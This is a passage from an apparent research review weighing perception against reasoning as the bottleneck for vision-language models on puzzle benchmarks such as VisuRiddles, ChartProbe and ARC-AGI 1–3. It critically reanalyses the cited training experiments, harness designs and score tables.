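| Time word | Pairs | Qwen2.5-VL: text only | With video | LLaVA-OneVision: text only | With video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After | 443 | 42% | 56% | 36% | 65% |
| Before | 115 | 82% | 70% | 75% | 40% |
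| Beginning or start | 42 | 45% | 60% | 88% | 86% |
| End | 106 | 59% | 71% | 35% | 62% |
| When | 195 | 42% | 41% | 27% | 28% |
| While | 523 | 12% | 13% | 25% | 17% |
| Others | 176 | 63% | 66% | 60% | 68% |

The items with "while" account for the below-chance result. Without them, accuracy calculated from the table is about 58% for Qwen2.5-VL and 57% for LLaVA-OneVision. A model that only failed to see the order of events would get about half of the "while" items right, so the scores of 13% and 17% must come from a strong preference for the other sentence. Qwen2.5-VL's score was almost the same without the video.

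The scoring method makes such a bias likely. Here the researchers added up the log-probabilities that a model assigned to the words of each sentence and counted the sentence with the higher total as the model's choice, rather than asking the model for an answer. An unusual word or a longer phrase lowers the total regardless of what the video shows.

The video also did little to help the models tell "before" from "after". With the two words weighted equally, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 62% without the video and 63% with it, while LLaVA-OneVision went from about 56% to 53%. The video made both models choose "after" more often, which raised one score and lowered the other.

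When the models instead had to answer "A" or "B", their accuracy on the same temporal items was 77% and 73%, so they could solve many items that the sentence scores counted as failures. The measurements at each layer also used the sentence scores. The late shift towards the wrong sentence may therefore largely reflect the word bias growing near the output rather than a loss of information about time.

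## Training models to see better

If poor perception keeps a model from solving puzzles, training it on perception alone should raise its puzzle scores. A study that tests this must rule out other causes of a gain. The training must not teach the puzzles' rules, the test puzzles must be new to the model, and separate questions should confirm that perception improved. The study also needs a comparison model trained on something else in the same format, because a model can score higher just by learning to answer briefly.

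GridProbe's training on board reading met most of these conditions for one kind of game. When scores don't rise, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may reason poorly or may not apply its new skill to the new pictures.

### The VisuRiddles benchmark

Yan and colleagues, whose hexagon puzzle appeared earlier, trained a model on abstract puzzles. Their benchmark, VisuRiddles, has 1,000 items, of which 800 are four-option multiple-choice questions from the Chinese civil service examination. These cover number (250 items), solid shapes (156), "style", which mostly means combining two figures into a third (117), position (111), attributes such as symmetry (97), and a mixed group (69). The other 200 are Raven-type matrices with eight options and Sudokus that count as correct only if the whole grid is right. Guessing would give a score of about 21% overall.

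People's scores ranged from 58.8% on solid shapes to 67.9% on position, according to data from a Chinese exam-preparation platform. They presumably saw the figures correctly and made most of their errors because they couldn't find the rule. A model with perfect perception and human-level reasoning would therefore miss more than a third of the exam items. The best model without special training, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, scored 34.9% on the full benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (33.9%) and GPT-5 (28.7%), all from 2025.

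Yan and colleagues also wrote a program that generates new puzzles. It selects a rule, a layout and a set of icons, then draws the puzzle and writes an exact description from the same data. For a figure made of triangles, the description might list triangles 1, 3 and 5 as filled. The researchers gave two models a sample of these puzzles, first as pictures and then as descriptions.

| Type of puzzle | GPT-4o: pictures | Descriptions | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: pictures | Descriptions |
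|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 35% | 62% | 41% | 73% |
| Style | 32% | 53% | 43% | 83% |
| Attributes | 38% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Position | 36% | 68% | 32% | 79% |
| Solid shapes | 32% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 15% | 0% | 65% |
| Raven | 20% | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| Published average | 27.6% | 60.1% | 30.9% | 73.6% |

(GPT-4o's seven scores with descriptions actually average 57.6%, so the published 60.1% may be a mistake.)

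The gains are large, but exact descriptions may include part of the solution. Both models solved every puzzle about solid shapes, although these require unfolding a cube or working out a view from the side. GPT-4o solved only 15% of the Sudokus when given all the digits, so it probably didn't fold cubes flawlessly in text. More likely, the descriptions made the matching option easy to identify. In the style puzzles, a numbered list of filled triangles also tells the solver how to divide the figure, which someone looking at the picture has to work out.

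Most Raven puzzles remained unsolved even with exact descriptions, so perception can't have been the only obstacle. The Raven and Sudoku scores are all multiples of five, which would fit a test with 20 puzzles of each type. If so, GPT-4o's gain on Raven was a single puzzle. The generated matrices seem to differ from those in the benchmark, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 62% right from pictures.

Yan and colleagues deliberately made the generated puzzles easier to reason about than the exam questions. As in Sokoban, perception problems show more clearly in the score when the reasoning is easier. Exact descriptions would probably help less on the exam questions.

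### What the training taught

Yan and colleagues then used the generator to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. They first trained it on 20,000 puzzles with worked solutions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the solutions from the descriptions, without the pictures, and the researchers had discarded any that reached a wrong answer. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts puzzles and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This stage used 4,000 puzzles and rewarded correct answers in the required format. The researchers call the finished model PAVR.

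| Training | VisuRiddles score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 29.4% |
| Descriptions only | 33.3% |
| Descriptions with reasoning | 39.5% |
| Descriptions with reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 46.8% |

Training on descriptions alone, which is closest to practice in perception, added 8.7 points. The complete training added 22.2 points, so about 60% of the improvement came only with steps that also teach reasoning. Worked solutions show how to state a rule and check each option against it, and reinforcement learning rewards anything that leads to the right answer. The results therefore support the claim that fine-grained perception is one of the bottlenecks, which is weaker than Yan and colleagues' conclusion that it is the primary one.

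Reinforcement learning added 4.8 points to the untrained model and 7.3 to the model already trained on worked solutions. Reasoning practice may help more once a model can read the figures, but the worked solutions also taught reasoning, which could explain the larger gain instead.

Even the 8.7 points may not come entirely from better perception. Yan and colleagues took the generator's rules from the same kind of exam as the test questions. A model trained to describe right angles, enclosed regions and axes of symmetry also learns which features are likely to matter, which makes the rule easier to find. A useful comparison would be a model trained on the same puzzles with only the answers.

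PAVR solved 222 more items than the untrained model, and 46 of those were Sudokus, which the untrained model never solved. On the 800 exam questions alone, the category scores imply a rise from 24.8% to 44.6%, compared with about 62% for people.

The improvement was much smaller on VisuLogic, a benchmark from another group that also tests quantity, position, style and spatial relations. PAVR scored 30.6% there, the untrained model 26.0% and people 51.4%. On style questions, PAVR did worse than the untrained model (30.0% against 37.8%). The training therefore seems to have taught mostly skills specific to the kinds of puzzle the generator makes. Perception could still have improved more broadly if reasoning was the main limit on the VisuLogic score, but Yan and colleagues did not test perception separately.

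### Practice in perception alone

In *ChartProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) trained three open models on simple questions about 1,000 bar charts, leaving out complex reasoning. Perception questions, such as which bar is tallest, could be answered without reading a value. Grounding questions required matching a label to its bar, and simple-reasoning questions required one calculation. The researchers didn't change the vision encoder, so any improvement had to come from better use of the vectors it already produced.

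Khoshnoodi and Bargal then tested the models on complex questions about new bar charts, pie charts and CLEVR scenes, which are computer-drawn arrangements of solids. After perception training alone, all three models did better on all three kinds of picture. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 20.2% to 42.6% on CLEVR. They conclude that better basic skills improve complex reasoning.

The results for InternVL3.5-8B point to another explanation.

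| InternVL3.5-8B trained on | Bar charts: perception | Bar charts: complex questions | CLEVR: perception | CLEVR: simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.8% | 24.0% | 86.1% | 13.6% |
| Perception | 85.9% | 36.7% | 90.6% | 80.1% |
| Grounding | 42.3% | 36.5% | 89.7% | 85.5% |
| Simple reasoning | 46.2% | 36.6% | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Perception and grounding | 85.2% | 28.5% | 89.4% | 88.2% |
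| All three | 86.6% | 35.6% | 95.8% | 90.6% |

Perception training raised the perception score on bar charts by 49 points and grounding training raised it by less than 6, yet both raised the score on complex questions by the same amount. On CLEVR, the model answered 86% of the perception questions correctly before training, and that score barely changed. Better perception therefore can't explain why its simple-reasoning score rose from 14% to 80%.

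Learning to give short answers could raise a model's score on complex questions, which measures how closely the spelling of its answer matches the correct one. If the correct answer is "12", the reply "The answer is 12" gets only about 22%. Khoshnoodi and Bargal chose this measure because it gives partial credit, having noticed that many answers had the right content in the wrong form. A model that has learned to write just "12" still scores higher, and every version of the training would teach it to do so.

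LLaVA-1.6 scored 0.3% on perception of bar charts before training. Khoshnoodi and Bargal take this to mean that it couldn't read the charts. But some of the questions have only a few possible answers, so blind guesses in the right format should have scored higher. Training the models to give short answers to questions that need no picture would show how much of their improvement came from learning the answer format.

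*Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) has a better control. It trained three open models on 8,000 simple pictures of one to ten black dots or coloured polygons. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted 76% of the dot pictures and 54% of the polygon pictures correctly. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 73.5% to 84.8% on realistic generated pictures and from 58.8% to 64.2% on an outside set of counting questions.

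The three models gained 0.9 to 1.9 points on average across three general tests of visual reasoning, which include mathematics problems and questions about everyday scenes. When Che and colleagues trained a model in the same way to recognise colours and shapes, its reasoning did not improve, so the answer format probably did not cause the gains from training on counting.

However, counting requires more than perception, because the model has to separate the objects and keep a total. Che and colleagues found that counting shares more than a third of its most important attention heads with reasoning tasks, while colour recognition shares very few. Practice at keeping track of several objects may therefore transfer better than practice at only naming their properties. This remains tentative because the gains on general tests are small, and none of those tests consists of abstract puzzles.

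Training on relations doesn't necessarily improve recognition either. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that LLaVA-NeXT detected whether an object was present with 86% accuracy both before and after training on chains of cause and effect. The same paper reports that LLaVA-RLHF still did badly on causal structure, although its developers had trained it to avoid reporting objects that aren't there. The second result is weaker evidence, because the paper doesn't compare LLaVA-RLHF before and after that training.

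Training on a narrow task can also damage other skills. In ChartProbe, grounding training lowered InternVL's simple-reasoning score on bar charts by 17.9 points, but training on all three skills avoided the loss. However, *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which training on matrix puzzles left a model's general abilities intact.

None of these experiments trained a model on one relation between abstract shapes, such as containment, and tested it on another, such as symmetry, while controlling for answer format. Without such a test, it is unclear whether a model can learn to perceive relations in general or has to learn them one at a time.

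### Solving ARC as an image problem

Researchers can also build a model around the grid's layout from the start. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained a network that uses no language and has 18 million parameters, about 400 times fewer than a 7-billion-parameter language model. They treat an ARC task as image-to-image translation, in which the network predicts the colour of every output cell from the input grid.

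The software enlarges each grid by a random whole-number factor and places it at a random position on a 64-by-64-pixel canvas. The network processes the canvas in 2-by-2-pixel patches, so a patch can contain parts of several cells. A learned vector, the task token, identifies which task's rule the network should apply. Hu and colleagues trained the network on the 400 public ARC training tasks, plus about 1,000 generated examples for each task.

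A new task has no learned token yet, so the network trains again on the task's two to four examples, along with flipped, rotated and recoloured copies. This takes about 70 seconds. The network then predicts the answer for each of 510 enlarged and shifted versions of the test grid, and submits the two most common predictions as its two permitted attempts.

The network solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. Combining it with a second type of image network raised this to 60.4%, about the same as the human average of 60.2%. Without voting, a single prediction from one version of the grid was correct for only 35.9% of the tasks. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the single network scored 8.3% and the combination 11.1%.

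Hu and colleagues also measured how much the visual design contributed. A basic version that treated the grid as a sequence of cells scored 26.8%. Position encodings for rows and columns raised this to 43.0%, larger patches to 45.4%, random shifts to 48.3% and random enlargement to 54.5%. In the finished network, however, going back to one-dimensional positions lowered the score by only 3.5 points, presumably because the later additions supply some of the same information about which cells are neighbours.

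These results show that how a grid is represented can make a large difference even when perception is perfect. The network receives the exact colour of every cell as a number, so it never has to recognise a colour or find a cell border. "Vision" in the paper's title refers to processing the grid in two dimensions. The results therefore don't show that a vision-language model would do better on ARC if it read pictures more accurately. But they suggest that rows of digits are a poor format for finding many ARC rules, which is another reason not to treat scores on text as scores with perfect perception.

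Part of the gain also comes from assumptions about the rules. Random shifts and enlargements train the network to apply a rule the same way regardless of the grid's position on the canvas or its size. This excludes many possible rules before the network receives any examples, which most people would call help with induction.

### Adding marks to the picture

Some methods make a picture easier to use without changing the model. For example, printed row and column numbers helped several models in GridProbe. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested numbers, grey shading and grid lines on otherwise identical pictures. They argue that models often have a "reference gap", meaning that they see the objects but lose track of which one they are referring to.

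In one task, models had to count shapes of a certain class, such as triangles or parallelograms. Claude Opus 4.7 counted all the shapes correctly in 96.5% of the pictures. Shown one shape at a time, it correctly judged whether the shape belonged to the class in 95.9% of cases. Yet it counted the shapes of that class correctly in only 72.0% of the pictures. Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude that most counting errors don't come from missing or misreading individual shapes.

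Misread shapes could explain all of Claude's counting errors, because even a small error rate per shape adds up over a whole picture. The pictures contain 19 shapes on average. If Claude judged each shape correctly with a probability of 95.9%, independently of the rest, it would judge all 19 correctly only about 45% of the time. Its actual score of 72.0% is higher than that.

The experiments with numbered shapes are better evidence for a reference gap. Printing a number above every shape raised counting accuracy by an average of 11.3 points across five models, even though a number doesn't make a triangle easier to recognise. Extra marks don't always help, since shading the shapes added only 1.7 points and grid lines lowered accuracy by 4.1.

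Without numbers, GPT-5.4 mini used vague phrases such as "the upper-left one", or no clear reference, in 84.5% of its answers. With numbers, it referred to them in 86% of its answers and gained about 17 points. Claude gained only about 6 points, roughly a fifth of its gap to a perfect score.

Chen, Xu and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 to 235 billion parameters. Numbers improved counting in all of them, by 9.0 to 23.5 points.

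Other marks seem to have helped with ordinary perception. When the researchers printed the hours on clock faces, Claude read 28.6% of individual clocks to within five minutes, up from 10.6%. This task doesn't require keeping track of several objects. Shading the inside of an angle roughly halved the cases in which Claude and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite measured the wrong side of it.

An agent can also add the marks itself. Chen, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 instructions and a small program for drawing numbers, grids and shading on street maps. Drawing was optional, and the model did it in 57 of 100 tasks. Its average score over all 100 tasks rose by about 4 points, too little to rule out chance with a sample of this size.

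### Looking at the picture again

Tools for cropping, enlarging and measuring can help when a model can't make out enough detail at first. Beger and colleagues found a fivefold gain on abstract pictures of grids when o3 could use Python. But a second look helps only if the model examines the right part of the picture and revises its answer if the new detail contradicts it.

In *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate image tools such as cropping. They ran the real tools on training pictures and converted the results into codes. The model learned to write these codes in its reasoning, which avoids the delay of running a tool each time.

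GPT-5.5 then sorted 8,230 of the model's responses to general picture questions, from high-resolution photographs to mathematics problems. Among the 3,657 failures, it attributed 1,758 (48%) to perception, 724 (20%) to reasoning and 517 (14%) to missing knowledge. The rest were mixed or had other causes, such as correct reasoning followed by the wrong final answer. The proportions may be quite different for abstract puzzles such as Bongard problems or ARC.

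Responses with perception errors had a median length of 216 tokens, almost the same as for correct responses (214), while those with reasoning errors had a median of 304.5. Chen, Chen and colleagues infer that models don't correct a misreading by reasoning for longer. The lengths alone are weak evidence for this, because questions that mainly test perception tend to get shorter responses whether or not the answer is right.

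Another of their experiments provides better evidence. To see how much the written reasoning matters, they trained the model for longer, mostly on easy questions, until its reasoning shrank to about ten tokens. Its score fell by 12.2 points on tests of reasoning but only 2.6 on tests of perception. Most of what the model got right on the perception tests evidently didn't depend on long reasoning.

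The imitated second look also contributed little. When the researchers replaced the codes with meaningless placeholders in the first stage of training, the perception score fell only from 71.2% to 70.6%. In one published failure, the model misread the picture, produced codes to examine it again, and kept the wrong reading. Real crops of the picture may work better, since they give the model new detail.

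Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests frontier models on 161 tasks about scientific images. Models can use tools to run code and inspect the images any number of times. A task counts as solved only if the model answers it correctly in three separate runs. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Claude used 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

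Claude might still have scored lower without the extra calls. Running each model with and without the tools, as Beger and colleagues did with Python, could show whether the calls helped, which a comparison between different models can't do.

In one task, the models had to find protein spot 22 in a laboratory image and read its molecular weight from a scale. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and gave the correct range, 40 to 50 kilodaltons, after six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the scale, calculated the weight, and also answered correctly, after 18 turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at 20 views, with grids and reference lines, but answered 50 to 70. It apparently measured the position of the printed label "22" instead of the faint spot the label's arrow pointed to.

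## What moved the public ARC scores

Public ARC scores run from 2020 to December 2026 and include those of the strongest models. Scores on the first two versions of ARC rose from about zero to over 90%. A rise caused by better vision would be strong evidence for a perception bottleneck. Whether better vision could have caused it depends on what input the models receive.

### Numbers instead of pictures

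In official tests of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, models get the grids as numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the input as two-dimensional arrays of integers. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that maintains ARC, states in its testing policy that a model doesn't have to accept pictures to take part. The model returns the answer grid directly, without Python or other tools unless ARC Prize declares them.

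The model also receives the games in ARC-AGI-3 as text. After each move, it gets a text version of the new frame and the current level, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). To click on a cell, it gives two coordinates between 0 and 63, as ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains. The two test setups ARC Prize now uses for these games differ in how they handle memory, so the input is presumably still text in both.

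These runs therefore don't use a vision encoder, and "perception" can only mean rebuilding a two-dimensional layout from a sequence of numbers. A model can be much better at this than at reading pixels, as o3 was in the experiments by Beger and colleagues.

People see the same tests as coloured cells on a screen. ARC Prize tries to use the same procedure for people and models so that neither group gets extra information. Both groups do get the same information, but in different formats.

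### From 5% to over 90%

According to François Chollet's December 2024 announcement of o3's results, quoted in Willison (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training tasks, but the test tasks were not public.

On ARC-AGI-2, which has harder rules, the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per task (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen led with 91.25%, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that this score won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Vahdati and colleagues put the average person at 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

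The accompanying table also includes other scores that Vahdati and colleagues list, and the scores of the solver in Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

| System | Reported | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – |
| o3, standard computation | December 2024 | 75.7% | – |
| NVARC, competition winner | November 2025 | – | 24.0% |
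| GPT-5.2 Pro | Early 2026 | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| Land's solver | February 2026 | 94.5% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | Over 96% | 84.6% |
| Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | December 2026 | – | 91.25% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware and are tested on a more closely guarded set of tasks, while the commercial models run on their companies' servers.

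GPT-4o and o3 both received the puzzles as numbers, so better picture reading can't explain the largest jump in scores. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper attributes the jump to the ability to reason at length before answering. Language models without this ability still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But lengthy reasoning also gives a model time to work out which digits form a shape, so some of the gain could come from better perception of the text.

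Practice is another possible cause. A developer can have a model invent and solve ARC-style tasks, then train on the solutions that a program confirms. With millions of such tasks, little in a new test task would be unfamiliar. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with frontier models, whether by design or not. In one official run, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model had learned from ARC data, but not how much that raised its score. Practice would improve both the reading of number grids and the search for rules, so higher scores from practice wouldn't show which of the two had held scores down.

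### What the strongest ARC-AGI-2 solvers do

Some systems built on top of the models do use pictures. Land's solver generates up to 29 candidate answers for each task, some from text, some from images and some by writing code. A judge model then runs three times, each time reading the reasoning for all the candidates together and picking the best two. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the solver submits the two grids with the most points.

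This system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task, 18.7 points more than the best single model at the time. Land credits the variety of the candidate answers. On hard tasks, often only a few attempts reach the right answer, and changing the format tends to lead the model to different guesses. So pictures are useful here even if the model reads them less accurately than text. But the 18.7 points can't all come from pictures, since the solver also had code, more attempts and the judges. On the public tasks, the judges recovered seven answers that a majority vote would have missed.

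All 29 candidates from Land's solver failed on one task. Each grid in the task contains shapes that a person might see as spaceships, with coloured particles inside at the exhaust end. The rule removes the particles and extends them from the nose, in the direction of travel. To solve the task, a model has to recognise what is inside each shape and which way the shape points. It could fail because it doesn't see these features or because it never considers a rule based on them, and the wrong grids alone don't show which.

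*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model independently write and test programs that turn the input grids into the output grids. Another agent inspects the results and revises the answers. Much of the remaining work went into fitting a 176-billion-parameter model onto four modest graphics cards by removing parts of it and storing its numbers in only three bits each. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score.

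Writing programs changes what the model has to perceive. A few lines of code can find every connected shape in a number grid without error, and running the program on the examples exposes mistakes in reading the grid as well as mistakes in the rule. Such systems show that a solver can get around weak perception of number grids without better vision, but their success doesn't establish whether perception or rule-finding was the bottleneck.

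### The same model with a better memory

ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on small games without telling it the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels and appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The score depends on the number of moves. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gives the formula for one level as

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the model's number. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels count more, with level 2 weighted twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a game with six levels, a model that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or 29%. Reasoning and running code don't count as moves.

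Frontier models scored below 1% when the full benchmark came out in March 2026. The table shows the official scores since then. The first two models were scored with the only official setup at the time. The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the GPT-6 Astra scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three rows from Faisal.

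| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software that feeds inputs to a model and stores its notes. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models, and it carries forward the notes a model selects. A provider adapter uses the company's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long conversations (OpenAI calls this summarising "compaction").

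OpenAI had tested these two features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. At the time, the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, leaving the model a record of its moves with brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could look back over at most about 42 frames. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

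Sol received the same kind of text frames in both runs, so the gain didn't come from clearer input. OpenAI attributes it to Sol no longer having to reinterpret the game at every move. Reinterpreting the game means working out again what the shapes on the board are, what the moves do and what the goal might be. Each repetition is another chance to make a mistake, so better memory may have reduced errors of perception as well as reasoning.

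GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning efforts fit this explanation. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium up. Longer reasoning evidently helped the model make up for what it lost between moves, so it made little difference when nothing was lost. ARC Prize observed that Astra described the games as compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

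Other builders found similar effects with their own software. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against past moves, and plan with it. Strands Agents kept the history in a file that the agent could search. According to Faisal, a similar idea by Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first prize for competition papers.

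These scores are less reliable than the official ones because they come from the public games, which builders can study. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues also reran it with another model or setting and kept the better result. Familiarity with a game can make a large difference. In an experiment described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

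The 97.1% doesn't justify The Decoder's inference that perceiving the game is not the bottleneck, since a harness made for one game may identify its shapes for the model. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is much better evidence for this, because the games weren't public and the adapter contained nothing specific to them. If the input was text, Astra must have read the number grids well enough for nearly every level, so an inability to read them can't be the main reason for its lower score with the standard harness.

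This success doesn't carry over to pictures in general, since the same model was far behind people on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*.

### Does perception govern ARC-AGI-3?

Banwait argues that how a grid is presented to the model affects the score much more than planning does. In his account, writing the grid as a sequence of numbers removes the information about which cells are neighbours. The model then gets the board wrong and wastes moves as a result.

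In an experiment on the first level of one public game, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same board in four forms.

| What the model received | Moves |
|---|---|
| The grid as numbers | 200–300, without reaching the goal |
| A rendered picture | 12–24 |
| The picture and a description of its structure | 12 |
| The same, with Python | 6 |

People need about 10 moves. The difference between the first two rows is very large, but Banwait ran each condition only once, on one easy level, and calls the test exploratory. A model that goes wrong early can wander for hundreds of moves, so a single failed run is not a good estimate of the model's usual performance.

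Banwait credits over 90% of the improvement to presenting the board better. This holds for the number of moves but not for the score. With a baseline of 10 moves, the formula gives a score of 17% to 69% with the picture alone, 69% with the picture and a description, and the maximum of 115% once the model could also use Python. If the model took 24 moves with the picture alone, the picture contributed less to the final score than either the description or Python.

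In a second test, on a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone. Given both screenshots and a briefing on what each object was, how the game worked and which parts depended on each other, it solved the level in six moves. Banwait concludes that the model could already plan and had only misperceived the board. But the briefing also gave it the rules of the game, which a player normally has to discover by reasoning about the effects of moves.

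Banwait then built an agent called Sarbloh around an ordinary program that reads the exact grid. In about 35 milliseconds, the program lists the objects, tracks them between frames, and works out relations such as which areas a player could reach. It also proposes a role for each object and a move to test that role. On 23 games not used to develop the program, it reconstructed every cell correctly, but the roles it proposed were right only 6% to 50% of the time. Even with the exact layout, the program had difficulty working out what the objects were for. A single frame doesn't show whether a small red square is the player, a button or a move counter, so finding out takes experiments, which is closer to induction than to perception.

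The most relevant test compares the complete agent with and without the program's briefing. On the public games, it scored 59.4% without the briefing and 63.5% with it. Banwait attributes 72% of the score lost in the run without the briefing to misperception. If that applies to all 40.6 missing points, misperception accounts for about 29 of them, of which the briefing recovered only about 4. Each score comes from a single run, so the 4-point gain could be due to chance.

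On the competition's hidden games, Sarbloh scored 16.53%, compared with 1.21% for the winner of an interim prize in June. That winner used an older and smaller language model, so the increase doesn't measure the value of better perception. Frieder's agent is a closer comparison because it used the same language model as Sarbloh, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with the same type of graphics card and nine-hour limit. It scored 75.56%. The two agents may not have faced exactly the same hidden games, but the difference is very large. Frieder's agent tests ideas about the rules with short series of moves, and records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. One of the selected entries also used a version of the model further trained with reinforcement learning.

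The June results themselves give better support for the value of pictures. ARC Prize reports that all three winners showed their models a rendered image of the board. The first-place team, Tufa Labs, also provided the grid as text and a tool for enlarging regions. It credited its gains to using images alongside text and to better language models, and found that hand-made tools did harm. Even with images, its small model scored only 1.21% in June. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%.

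These results suggest that the board's format can greatly affect how a particular model does on a particular level, but not that perception is the main factor in scores across the benchmark. Frontier models now score nearly 100%, presumably with the boards given as number grids, and the largest documented gains for a fixed model came from better memory and other changes to the harness.

### Visual skill or general reasoning?

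ARC tasks may favour human vision, so the gap between people and models may have measured visuospatial skill more than general reasoning. This is one objection to the earlier impression that low scores proved models couldn't reason about anything new.

ARC's design partly supports this objection. Its tasks avoid language and cultural knowledge and rely on a few basic ideas, such as objects that persist, symmetry, inside and outside, and things that fall or bounce. People perceive many of these almost immediately. Someone who looks at a coloured grid sees a hollow square with a dot in it and can start looking for the rule, while a model that receives the grid as digits must first find the square. People's difficulty with grids printed as digits also suggests that the tasks don't test only reasoning.

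Solvers with built-in spatial assumptions also do surprisingly well. Examples include the small image network by Hu and colleagues and AlexNot, which Case and Danger present in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for the basic ideas that ARC relies on. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks for less than a hundredth of a cent per task. Most frontier models of early 2025 scored lower, although AlexNot hardly reasons more generally than they did.

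The benchmark's designers take the opposite view. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the challenge is meant to be reasoning, not perception, which is why the games wait for the player to move.

Human solving times offer some support for this. People take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, although both use the same kind of grid. Vision can't explain much of the extra time unless the newer grids are far harder to see. More likely, people see the shapes quickly in both and spend the extra time looking for a rule with several steps.

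The designers also point out that ARC scores rose when models learned to reason at length, and that the same models became useful for programming. According to Faisal, ARC Prize sees the skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and memory, at work in the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem unrelated to coloured grids. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because models improved at almost everything in the same period, so a test of pure visuospatial skill might have shown the same rise.

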